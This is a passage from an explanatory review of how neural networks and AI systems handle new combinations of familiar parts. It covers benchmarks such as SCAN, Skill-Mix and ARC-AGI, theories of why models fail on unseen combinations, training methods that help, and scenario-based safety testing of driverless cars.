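For SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni made the episodes by shuffling the meanings of existing words, so that "jump" might mean WALK in one episode and LOOK in another. On the "jump" split, the error rate fell from 99.27% with standard training to 0.22% with training on these episodes. It also fell from 51.13% to 0.04% on held-out uses of "around right", and from 100% to 0.06% on "opposite right". On the 18 COGS gaps that involve familiar words in new roles, it fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. By 2023, then, a transformer with ordinary training already got about 94% of these COGS cases right, so older scores may understate what ordinary training can achieve.

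The method had a 100% error rate on longer outputs in SCAN and on the three COGS gaps that involve new sentence structures. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the query is new. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) describes this as two kinds of generalization at once. Within an episode the network faces a combination it has never seen, but the episode is a routine task because the network has practised on thousands like it.

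Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, examined how new the test episodes were in another part of the 2023 study, where the network learned small artificial languages. Made-up words in these languages stand for colours or for operations such as repeating a sequence. Lake and Baroni had tested the network on languages whose exact rules were absent from training, but rules can be new merely because the words are assigned to different operations. When Woydt and colleagues ignored which word stood for which operation, 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a set of operations that had already occurred together in the 100,000 training episodes. The equivalent mistake in a driving test would be to hold out red pickups under tow but train on blue ones.

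They also ran the published model ten times on every query. In its three worst episodes out of 200, it got 41%, 52% and 54% right. In the worst one, it confused a word that means "twice" with a word that means "three times", although the examples contained enough information to tell them apart. These extremes don't show the model's average performance, but they fit the unsystematic behaviour that Goodale and Mascarenhas found in the same model.

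A network can also pass a held-out test for reasons that have little to do with recombining parts. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, tested three standard networks on moving a coloured shape in a picture. Shape, colour and direction of movement have two values each, which makes eight combinations. The training set contained four of them. Of the other four, three differ from the nearest training combination in one value and the last differs in two. All three networks learned the training combinations. On the combinations that differ in one value, a transformer got about 40% of the pictures right and the other two networks no more than 10%. On the combination that differs in two, all three networks got every picture wrong.

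Dimitriadis and Samothrakis then designed a network with a built-in tendency to copy whole rows and columns of the picture. It scored 100% on every held-out combination in the movement test because its design happened to suit movement. When the task was to rotate the shape, the same network solved only part of the test, even one step away. They argue that testers should use several tasks and also look at what a network has learned internally. Few testers of commercial systems can look inside the network, but anyone can add a second task.

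### When nobody knows the training data

The networks in these experiments were small and learned one artificial task from scratch, so their results don't predict how a current language model would do. The model that Lake and Baroni used for their artificial languages in 2023 had about 1.4 million parameters. Testing a current model on SCAN, COGS or CFQ wouldn't help much either. All three datasets have been public for years, so the model may have been trained on the test questions and answers, and a high score could come from memorization.

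An outside tester can't hold combinations out of the training data once a model has been trained. Developers rarely publish their training data, and the data are so large that even a developer would struggle to prove that a given combination never occurs in them.

A substitute for holding combinations out is to draw them at random from a space so large that training can't have covered most of it. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose 5 skills from a list of 100, and adding a choice of 100 topics raises that to about 7.5 billion. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to 101 language skills that have an entry or listing on Wikipedia, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q"), and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. The test picks *k* skills and a topic at random and asks a model to write at most *k* −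 1 sentences on the topic that together illustrate every skill. This isn't easy for people either, as the researchers needed more than seven minutes on average to write a text with four skills.

GPT-4, the strongest model tested, earned full marks on 94% of two-skill combinations, 52% of four-skill combinations and 36% of five-skill combinations. An open model came second on five-skill combinations, with 8%.

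A large number of possible combinations doesn't prove that the model had never seen the ones it got right, since the training data are enormous too. Yu, Kaur and colleagues therefore estimated how many combinations the training data could contain. After removing the most common skills, they put the average skill in at most 1.44% of sentences, the average topic in at most 0.22%, and the size of the training data at no more than 50 billion sentences. If skills occur independently, the expected number of training texts with five given skills and a given topic is at most

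0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07.

So at most about 7% of the combinations should have appeared in training. On the strictest version of the test, which also penalised any text that named its skills, GPT-4 earned full marks on 12%. Even if it succeeded on every combination it had seen, about five in twelve of its successes would have been on new ones. With six skills, the same formula gives a limit of 0.1%, and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so nearly all its successes would have been on new combinations.

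The argument for six skills is much stronger than the one for five. If the true training data were twice as large as the estimate, about 14% of the five-skill combinations could have appeared in it, so GPT-4's 12% could come entirely from combinations it had already seen. For six skills, doubling the data would hardly matter. Both estimates assume that skills occur independently, which the researchers verified only for pairs. Rhetorical devices probably cluster in the same kinds of text, which would make some combinations far more common than estimated. The skill frequencies come from RedPajama, a public collection of text, rather than from GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI keeps secret.

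Skill-Mix was designed to detect new combinations. It is less suited to measuring the combination gap because it has no scores for single skills, but its results for pairs allow a rough estimate. GPT-4 illustrated both skills in 97% of pairs, counting the best of three attempts. If adding more skills made none of them harder to illustrate, GPT-4 should have succeeded on about 78% of combinations of five, assuming the three attempts were independent, or about 93%, assuming they always had the same result. It succeeded on 38%. The sentence limit can't explain the difference, since four sentences for five skills is more generous than one sentence for two. But the cause could be the difficulty of using five skills at once, whichever five they are.

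Grading is harder here than in SCAN, where an output is either right or wrong. GPT-4 gave the open model LLaMA-2-70B-Chat full marks on 28% of the pairs, while LLaMA-2-70B-Chat gave itself full marks on 90%. Human graders' scores differed more from one another than their average differed from GPT-4's.

A random test also loses its value if developers can train for it. Developers could work out the full lists of skills and topics from a few thousand sample prompts, and preliminary results suggested that training on such samples raises scores, so Yu, Kaur and colleagues released only a tenth of each list. A tester who draws combinations of tools or road conditions should likewise keep the list private or replace part of it from time to time.

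### ARC-AGI-2

Researchers can also keep test problems out of the training data by writing entirely new ones and keeping them hidden. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *ARC-AGI-2*, using puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows usually two to five pairs of grids, in which an unstated rule turns one grid into the other. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

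The first version of the test, ARC-AGI-1, dates from 2019. Most of its puzzles need only one or two steps of reasoning, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), and programs could solve many of them by trying huge numbers of rules. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues wrote puzzles that combine simple rules in new ways. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a frame, resize the coloured shapes and fit each into the hole that matches it. In another, the colour of the shapes' outline determines which side of the grid they stack up on. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle in the test, and about 75% of human attempts succeeded.

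In May 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5% as noise, so o3's ARC-AGI-2 score was effectively zero. Later that year, the best entry in the annual competition reached 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In the 2026 competition, four teams passed 85% and the best reached 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Their systems are open source and run offline.

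This rise shows that AI systems can now reliably combine several simple rules in arrangements that are new to them, on a test designed to expose failures to do so. Statements from a few years ago that neural networks can't do this, or struggle badly with it, no longer describe the best systems. For instance, *Compositional-ARC* (2025) reported that large language models still struggled with tests of systematic generalization.

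It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from better recombination, because nobody tests the rules in each puzzle separately. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are also longer. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people need about 30 seconds for a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 for one from ARC-AGI-2. Suppose an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle were equivalent to five ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, all of which the solver has to get right. With 53% accuracy on each, o3 would be expected to solve 0.53⁵, or about 4%, of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles even with no combination gap. Errors on the parts could therefore fully explain its score of 3%, and fewer such errors could fully explain the later rise.

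Practice may have played a role too. The hidden puzzles are new, but they share a format with the puzzles ARC Prize publishes for training, and a developer can generate many more in the same style. A model trained on these would be in the same position as Lake and Baroni's network, which handled new combinations well within a type of task it had practised but failed outside it.

The software around a model can also change its score. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer test with interactive games, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports a score of 99.9% with OpenAI's own setup. The setup alone raised the score by 37 points, so scores from different setups can't show whether one model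 recombines better than another.

ARC-AGI-2 also makes one part of the problem easier than it is on the road or in an office, because anyone who attempts a puzzle knows that it contains a new rule and has worked examples of that rule to study. The Waymo cars in Phoenix were given no warning that the situation was new and no worked examples of how to handle it.

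## Why models that know the parts fail on the whole, and when they succeed

A model gives an answer even for combinations missing from its training data. Whether that answer is right depends on how the model generalizes from the combinations it was trained on. Researchers have identified several ways this generalization fails, mostly in small networks, and each suggests combinations that a tester should try.

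### Adding up the parts

The simplest way to predict an unseen combination is to add up the effects of its parts. In a toy version of the Phoenix collision, a model predicts the angle between the direction a vehicle points and the direction it moves. Its training data cover three of the four combinations.

| | Parallel to the lane | Diagonal to the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Driving itself | 0° | 0° (a lane change) |
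| Under tow | 0° | not in training; the true answer is 30° |

A model that adds up effects will start from the ordinary case, add the effect of being under tow (none) and add the effect of being diagonal (none):

prediction = 0° + 0° + 0° = 0°.

The three trained cells settle the fourth, and they settle it wrongly, because the danger exists only in the conjunction. More examples of those three cells would not help. (Nothing public shows whether Waymo's software failed in this way.)

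Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, proved that a whole class of models has to fill gaps like this. They studied kernel models, which are simplified neural networks whose internal features stay fixed while training adjusts only the weight of each feature. The proof assumes that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share. With two factors, the model's output for a combination that was in the training data is

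*f* = *f*₁(first value) + *f*₂(second value) + *f*₁₂(the pair),

but for a new combination it is only

*f* = *f*₁(first value) + *f*₂(second value).

The term *f*₁₂ lets the model memorise any training set, including exceptions, but contributes nothing for a pair the model has never seen. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this *conjunction-wise additivity*.

With three or more factors, the model can also use any smaller combination that occurred in training. Suppose the training data had included vehicles towed at an angle on motorways. The model would then have a term for the pair "towed and angled", which it could in principle apply in a centre turn lane, even though the training data included no such tow there. A new combination is therefore more worrying if it contains a dangerous pair or triple absent from the training data than if it is new only as a whole.

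Even where effects really do add up, these models tend to get new combinations partly wrong. In one example, a model learns to add two numbers between −4 and 4. It sees them as arbitrary symbols, and the training data include only pairs that contain a zero. The model gets all of those right, but for 3 + 3 it predicts 4. During training, some of the credit for each answer went to the memorised pair, and that part is missing when the pair is new. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorization leak*. The model's answer is the true sum multiplied by

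*m* = *pS* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*S*),

where *S* is the share of the model's internal representation that encodes each number separately, and *p* is how many of the numbers appear in training with every possible partner. In the example, *S* is 0.4 and *p* is 1, so *m* is 2/3. If three numbers had appeared with every partner, *m* would be 0.86 and the answer about 5.1. A tester whose system outputs a quantity, such as a risk score, should therefore check whether its outputs for new combinations sit too close to the average.

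Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained three common types of image-recognition network on similar tasks. The additive formula predicted the networks' responses well. Responses to new combinations shrank as expected, and they shrank less with larger training sets. But adding up the parts can solve all of these tasks, and the experiments did not include language models, so the results don't establish that large models generally combine parts this way.

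Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and Shastry, in *When Does Composition Compose?*, propose a safety audit that predicts failures on new combinations from data about the parts alone. This may work when one rule governs all the combinations, but it can't predict an exception, because the data about the parts would be the same without it. In the toy example, the three trained cells in the table would look exactly the same if angled tows were harmless.

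### Taking a shortcut

In the toy example, the training data don't contain enough information to determine the right answer. Models also fail when the data are sufficient, because an easier pattern fits most of the examples.

Lippl and Stachenfeld built a task in which each input has a context and two features. The first feature decides the category in the first context, and the second feature decides it in the second. They left out of the training data every input in which the first feature indicated category 2 and the second indicated category 1. A model could then get two-thirds of the training examples right by always answering "category 1" in the first context and "category 2" in the second. This shortcut is always wrong on the missing inputs, and all three types of network scored worse than chance on them. When the researchers left out fewer combinations, the networks scored better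 than chance.

The same thing happens with physical robots. *Same Scene, Different Task* describes a robot arm that had to pick up a coloured cube and put it on a coloured plate. The researchers gave it 20 demonstrations for each of four pairings, all with matching colours, and then tested it on the other twelve as well. After standard training, the robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on the pairings it had seen and 9 of 60 on the new ones. When told to put the blue cube on the green plate, it put the blue cube on the blue plate. Because the colours matched in every demonstration, the robot had never needed the part of the instruction that named the plate.

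The researchers' remedy needs no new demonstrations. During training, they keep the camera image but change the instruction to a new pairing, such as blue cube and green plate. They then train the model to represent the current step internally as it does when carrying out that step in a real demonstration. This raised success on the new pairings to 43 of 60, with no loss on the old ones. In simulation, with three robot models, the method succeeded on 64–84% of new pairings. When the task also included pressing a coloured button, the rate fell to 32–63%, although these robots still succeeded at least 95% of the time on the combinations they had seen.

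A tester can look for shortcuts by finding values that always occur together in the training data, then writing test cases that separate them. If every demonstration of a refund in an agent's training data involves a polite customer, the tester should try a rude one.

### Matching remembered fragments

In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues argued that language models make errors on multi-step problems such as long multiplication because they often match fragments of a new problem to fragments of calculations from their training data, without learning the general procedure. This can produce partly correct answers. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get it from memory while getting the middle digits wrong. Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph of its steps and showed that performance can fall as the graph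 becomes more complex.

Their results describe the models of 2023, and today's do far better on such problems. The underlying worry has outlived them, though, because a model's accuracy on single steps depends on which inputs those steps receive. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* makes this precise with an upper limit:

chance of failing the whole task ≤ *C* × error rate on single steps.

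For each situation in which the model may have to carry out a step, we can divide the average number of times that situation comes up in a whole task by its share of the single-step data. *C* is the largest of these ratios.

Suppose every whole task passes once through a situation that makes up only 1 in 500 of the single-step examples, so *C* is at least 500. A model that always fails in this situation and never elsewhere would score 99.8% on single steps and 0% on whole tasks. Most real systems will do better than this worst case, but it shows why the inputs for single-step tests should come from real runs of the whole task. Inputs written separately may leave out situations that the whole task creates.

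### A context that keeps growing

Agents have a version of this problem even when every step is routine. The software around a model, often called a harness, usually adds each action and its result to the prompt before the model chooses the next one. At the fortieth step, the model may only need to open a file, but it has to choose that action based on a long history unlike anything in its training. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, argue that this is why agents become erratic on long tasks even when they can do each step.

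In one experiment measuring this effect, they selected 87 tasks involving long documents that their model, RLM-27B, solved 97.5% of the time. They then gave it four of these tasks in a row, showing each new task only after the model had answered the previous one correctly. If the sequence didn't make the tasks harder, the model should have finished all four about 90% of the time (0.975⁴). It did so 55.2% of the time, even with two attempts at each task.

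The tasks were unrelated, so a dangerous interaction between them can't explain the shortfall. Choosing tasks that the model had already solved may explain part of it, but could explain all of it only if the true success rate on single tasks were about 86% or lower.

### More data, bigger models and better coverage

Some of these failures shrink as models and training sets grow. Redhardt, Akram and Schug tested this in *Scale leads to compositional generalization* (2025) with multilayer perceptrons, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. They made a set of modules, each a block of numerical weights, and built each task by adding a few modules together to form a small function. Three modules can be chosen from 16 in 560 ways, and varying the strength of each module creates many more tasks. The researchers trained networks on some tasks and tested them on the rest.

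Performance on the held-out tasks improved as the number of training tasks and the size of the network increased. The number of training tasks needed for near-perfect performance also grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Bigger networks generalised better even though they have more room to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues' explanation is that, with enough tasks, the general rule is by far the simpler solution. They proved that a network can approximate the rule with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, while memorising every task would take exponentially more.

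This worked only if the training data covered the modules properly. Networks had trouble when a module never appeared in training, or when the modules fell into groups that were never combined with each other. They did worse when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common. The robot demonstrations with matching colours also had groups that were never combined, since blue cubes only went with blue plates and green with green. A developer who can collect only a few more demonstrations should therefore use them to link groups of values that have never occurred together.

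These results don't contradict Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory, because the two concern different cases. Redhardt and colleagues' networks could change their internal features during training, which kernel models can't do. And in their tasks, a single rule governed how all the modules combined, so every training task provided evidence about the held-out ones. But when a danger exists only in one pair, a larger network or more examples without that pair would not reveal it. Coverage may also be insufficient for other reasons, as it sometimes was in work by Chang and colleagues (2026) on matching patterns.

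The experiments used artificial tasks because the researchers had to know exactly which combinations were in the training data. Evidence from real language models is harder to interpret. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, argue that single skills are plentiful in training data while most complex combinations are rare. They trained a model on 4,000 instructions that each used one skill, then added 500 that each used two. Its score on a benchmark of difficult user requests rose from −22.75 to 23.91, on a scale that allows negative scores. That is a large gain for 500 examples, and some of it may have come from the quality of the new examples rather than the pairing of skills.

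Redhardt and colleagues also found that in networks that handled new combinations well, a simple linear probe could identify the parts of a task from the internal activations. Developers could check for this and treat poor probe results as a warning sign. Across four image generators, the same measure explained 49–76% of the variation in success between types of prompt, which included prompts such as "a panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt".

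### Training models to combine skills

Developers now improve language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches new skills or only makes a model use its existing ones more often. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this question with functions that transform strings of text and concluded that models do learn new skills, by combining old ones. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports that conclusion with an artificial system of rewriting rules, in which the researchers knew everything the model had learned beforehand. After reinforcement learning, the model solved held-out problems that the original model rarely solved, even with far more attempts.

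Training on small combinations can also help models solve larger ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next, then trained models on these pairs and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69.4% accuracy after training on pairs, compared with 40.3% after the same training on single problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy was 78.4% after training on pairs and 58.5% after training on single problems.

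Training on the parts alone is much less effective. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each skill above 69%, but in almost all cases the models still failed when a problem required two of the skills together. *Select and Improve* (2026) used arithmetic problems with three to five linked parts. Reinforcement learning on these problems substantially improved a model that had already seen worked examples with two parts, but brought no improvement without those examples, even though the model had all the separate skills. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. Both findings could be true if reinforcement learning only helps when a model already succeeds occasionally, so that there are successful attempts to reinforce.

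*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* compared training on single operations with training on sequences of operations, using data-structure tasks such as inserting items into a list and deleting them. Models trained on single operations improved at those but gained little on sequences that mixed them, while models trained on sequences improved at both. The difference was greatest when a model had to work out several branches separately and then merge the results. Every model was close to perfect on the single steps of that task, but the score of the model trained on single steps soon fell to almost zero on the whole task as problems got longer. Even the model trained on whole tasks did much worse on long problems than on short ones. In a pilot test with tool calls, practice with requests that needed one call likewise did not prepare a model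 well for requests that needed several.

Practising whole tasks brought only modest gains on the KD-trees mentioned earlier, which needed an unfamiliar operation. The gains were also modest when the researchers described a familiar task in a new way, for example by turning a data-structure problem into a story about clinic appointments. Tests should therefore include combinations described in the words real users will use.

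The arrangement of the parts matters too. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The models learned to handle more numbers than they were trained on and expressions of new shapes. But they remained weak at expressions with most of their structure on the right, such as 9 − (8 / (6 − (5 − 3))), possibly because a model writes from left to right and has to choose the 9 before working out the rest.

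The largest gain on mixed skills comes from *Skill-Entropy RL*, a training method that He and colleagues based on their measure of how hard it is to switch between skills. The model must name the skill it is using before each answer. Correctness determines 70% of the reward, and the other 30% depends on how closely the average switching difficulty of the named skills matches that of the correct sequence. On Skill²-Bench, the score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 34.4% to 68.4%, and that of a smaller model rose from 14.6% to 40.1%.

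Most of this gain came from practice on combined tasks rather than from the new reward. The larger model reached 58.8% after training on the same tasks with a reward for correct answers alone, so the new reward added 9.6 points. On planning, where the strongest models had lost the most accuracy in combined tasks, the model scored higher without the new reward (67.2%) than with it (55.8%). The new reward is also imprecise, since a wrong sequence of skills can earn it in full if its average difficulty happens to match.

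It is unclear how much of the combination gap the training closed, because improving the individual skills would also raise the score on combined tasks. Those skills must have improved, since He and colleagues report that the trained model did better on combined tasks than the original model did on single ones. The test tasks also came from the same generator as the training tasks, so the test measured performance on new combinations within a familiar type of problem.

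### Splitting a task so that each call is familiar

Developers can keep unfamiliar inputs from reaching a model instead of training it to cope with them. Zhang and colleagues studied software called a Recursive Language Model, which keeps a long input outside the prompt. The main model writes short programs that cut the input into pieces, send each piece to a fresh copy of the model and combine the answers. If a task asks how many of 10,000 customer messages are complaints, each copy judges only a few. The whole task may be unlike anything in training, but each call to the model looks ordinary. Zhang and colleagues call such a task *locally in-distribution*.

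To test this, researchers trained a model on short tasks and tried it on longer ones of the same type, in six sets. In the most extreme set, the model trained on texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens with two items to find, and was tested on texts of 2 to 4 million tokens with eight. In the other five, the test tasks were 2 to 16 times longer than the training tasks. With the splitting software, performance on the long tasks rose nearly in step with performance on the short ones. Without it, the model often learned the short tasks faster but improved less on the long ones. The software also helped a model transfer a method between subjects, for example from finding texts in a similar writing style to finding similar mathematics problems.

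The gains were much smaller when the test tasks called for a different way of splitting. Zhang and colleagues tried two models on eight harder benchmarks, with these average scores:

| Setup | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| With splitting software | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| With software, after reinforcement learning on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| With software, after reinforcement learning on tailored tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
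| With software, after training on worked examples of tailored tasks | not tested | 58.5 |

The software made the weaker model worse, and training on short tasks only brought it back to where it had been without the software. The software helped the stronger model a lot, but training on short tasks then added just 2.4 points. The best result, an increase of 12.4 points (26.9%) over the untrained model with the same software, required practice tasks designed for each benchmark. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote these tasks after studying separate examples from the same benchmarks. The tasks shared the test's solution methods but none of its content. The trained model, RLM-27B, passed work to fresh copies of itself in 97% of its attempts, up from 43%.

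The same approach recovered much of the loss on the four tasks in a row. Zhang and colleagues trained RLM-27B to solve one task and then hand the rest to a fresh copy of itself, which raised its success rate on all four from 55.2% to 77.5%. Suggesting this in the prompt, without the training, lowered the rate to 47.2%.

### Which combinations remain risky

Models now handle many combinations that follow a general rule well, if their training included practice at combining. Chains of familiar operations are the clearest case. Models now fail on these only to some degree, and developers can reduce the failures with more practice or with software that splits the work.

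The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Most of the successes come from mathematics, puzzles and data structures, where a program can check every answer and generate unlimited practice. Tasks involving a tow truck or an office inbox offer neither. The failures also come mostly from small models and artificial tasks, so the largest models may not share them to the same extent. The reasoning about what the training data can and can't teach carries over best to other models and tasks.

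Testers should therefore expect more failures where values that always appeared together in training no longer do, where a model has to merge several lines of work, and where a task's history is much longer than in training. Developers can find these cases by studying their data and logs. They can also fix many of them without having seen the exact combination, as the robot experiment shows.

Splitting a task does not protect against a danger that arises only when two conditions occur together, and can hide it. If one copy of a model checks that a vehicle is under tow and another checks that it is diagonal to the lane, each can be right, but neither has both facts. An agent that approves each step separately has the same problem. To catch the danger, someone has to suspect that the two facts interact, or a test has to combine them.

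## Listing the factors that can combine

Testers have to list conditions before they can combine them, and every later guarantee depends on that list. A covering array is a small set of tests that includes every pair or triple of listed values. It could still miss the Phoenix arrangement if nobody had listed the angle between a towed vehicle and its tow truck.

Engineers who test driverless cars turned to such lists because they couldn't show that the cars were safe through road driving alone. PEGASUS (2019), a German research project whose partners included BMW, Volkswagen and Bosch, put the average distance between fatal motorway accidents at 614 million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car has fatal accidents half as often, testers would have to drive it 6.14 billion kilometres. The project therefore tested selected scenarios in simulators and on test tracks as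 well as on the road.

### The six layers

PEGASUS sorted the contents of a traffic scene into six layers. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) extended the model from motorways to cities. The last column of the table below applies the layers to a car that cuts in on a motorway.

| Layer | Contents | Possible factor and values for a cut-in |
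|---|---|---|
| 1. Road and traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, permanent signs | Curve: none, gentle, sharp |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, trees, guardrails | Barrier beside the lane: yes, no |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks, covered markings | Markings: normal, temporary, covered |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, trailers, pedestrians, animals | Vehicle cutting in: car, lorry, car with trailer |
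| 5. Environmental conditions | Weather, light, state of the road surface | Surface: dry, wet, icy |
| 6. Digital information | Traffic-light states, messages between vehicles | Electronic speed limit: 80, 130 km/h |

An object can change layers. A standing tree belongs to layer 2, a falling tree to layer 4, and a tree that lies on the road throughout the scenario to layer 3. Without rules like these, two engineers could both list the same object, or each could assume that the other had listed it. Earlier versions of the model put traffic signs in layer 2, so anyone who merges two lists should check which version each follows.

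The model covers only what an observer could see or measure. It leaves out drivers' goals and the behaviour others expect of them. It also leaves out what one vehicle hides from another, although a tester can work that out from the vehicles' positions.

### From a sentence to a test

A layer model supplies the vocabulary, but a simulator needs exact numbers. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed three levels of description for getting from words to numbers. A *functional scenario* describes a situation in words so that experts can discuss it. A *logical scenario* replaces the words with ranges of numbers, and a *concrete scenario* uses one number from each range.

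Here is a cut-in on a wet motorway at all three levels. The two speeds in the concrete scenario come from a list of hazards by Hungar (2018), in *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing*, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| | Functional | Logical | Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car | Drives in the left lane | 80–130 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Other car | Is slower and moves over from the right lane | 60–120 km/h, always below the automated car's speed | 100 km/h |
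| Gap as it enters the lane | Short | 5–60 m | 10 m |
| Length of the lane change | Not stated | 2–6 s | 4 s |
| Road surface | Wet | Friction coefficient 0.4–0.7 | 0.5 |

In the concrete scenario, the automated car approaches the other car at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second. If its brakes take half a second to act, it uses up 4.2 of the 10 metres. To avoid a collision by braking alone, it must then lose the extra speed within 5.8 metres, which requires a deceleration of

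8.3² / (2 × 5.8) ≈ 6 m/s².

On the wet road, a friction coefficient of 0.5 limits deceleration to about 4.9 m/s², so the cars collide. On a dry road with a coefficient of 0.8, the limit is 7.8 m/s² and the car can slow down in time to avoid a collision. It can also avoid one on the wet road if the gap is 20 metres, because it then needs only 2.2 m/s². The collision therefore requires both the short gap and the wet road.

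This collision would be weak evidence of a combination failure in the software, since no amount of braking after the cut-in could prevent it. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that many tests of critical situations are unfair because no system could pass them. A tester should therefore check whether a car with the same brakes and tyres could pass. But the tester should also consider the car's speed before the cut-in, because a careful driver might already have slowed down in the rain.

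Some meaning can get lost between the levels. In the table, "wet" became a friction coefficient, but a wet road also produces spray and reflections. A simulation that changes only the friction tests the brakes without degrading the camera images. Menzel and colleagues also note that a single word can need many parameters. A truck, for instance, has dimensions, a weight and an engine power.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) uses a much smaller model, which defines a cut-in by only the distance between the vehicles and their difference in speed when it begins. Testers can explore two numbers thoroughly, but these two don't distinguish the wet version of the example from the dry one.

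Even the term "concrete scenario" is ambiguous, as *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) points out. It can mean the exact path of every vehicle or only one value for each listed attribute. If only the values are given, the simulator has to fill in the rest, so two teams could run the same concrete scenario with different traffic. Keeping a recording of each run is safer than keeping only the list of values.

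### The operational design domain

A developer can shorten the list by limiting where the system drives. The operational design domain sets out the conditions the developer intends the system to handle. Form (2018) describes the example system in PEGASUS, a "highway chauffeur" for motorways and similar roads with lane markings, at speeds up to 130 km/h, so its testers could leave out most of what happens at a city junction.

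The domain limits the developer's promise, but a pedestrian can still walk onto a motorway, and snow can cover the markings halfway through a trip. The list therefore needs some values from just outside the domain, as well as the moment when the car crosses its boundary. A domain can also leave out an important factor. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, objected to a draft of UN guidance because the operational design domain doesn't define traffic behaviour. Two cities could have the same roads, speeds and weather but drivers who merge very differently.

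### Known and unknown hazards

The international standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It calls their absence *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF. The Phoenix collisions are an example, because the cars' sensors and brakes could all have worked as designed while the software made a wrong prediction. The standard divides scenarios into four areas:

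| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A cut-in with a long gap that the system has passed | A cut-in with a short gap on a wet road |
| Unknown | An odd arrangement that nobody has tried but the system would handle | Probably the angled tow, before December 2023 |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas. They test known hazards and change the system until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also search for unknown hazards so they can do the same with those.

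By combining values from a factor list, a tester can find a hazardous arrangement that nobody had thought of. But if a hazard depends on a factor missing from the list, only luck or experience on the road will reveal it. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) report that the standard recommends exploring real traffic and testing fleets over long periods for unknown hazards. They reviewed ways to reduce road testing and found none that could fully replace it. They also note that the standard's search for hazards explicitly extends beyond the operational design domain.

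ISO 21448 calls for "sufficient coverage of the relevant scenario space" but leaves open how to divide up that space. ISO 34502, a 2022 standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, provides a method. For motorway traffic, it combines three kinds of road section (main road, merge and exit) with two manoeuvres by the automated car (keeping its lane and changing lanes) and four by another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, speeding up and slowing down). A tester can turn each of the 24 combinations into a logical scenario. The scheme is easy to check because every cell of the grid needs either a test or a reason for not having one. However, the grid has no separate cell for a vehicle being towed at an angle.

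### What regulators now require

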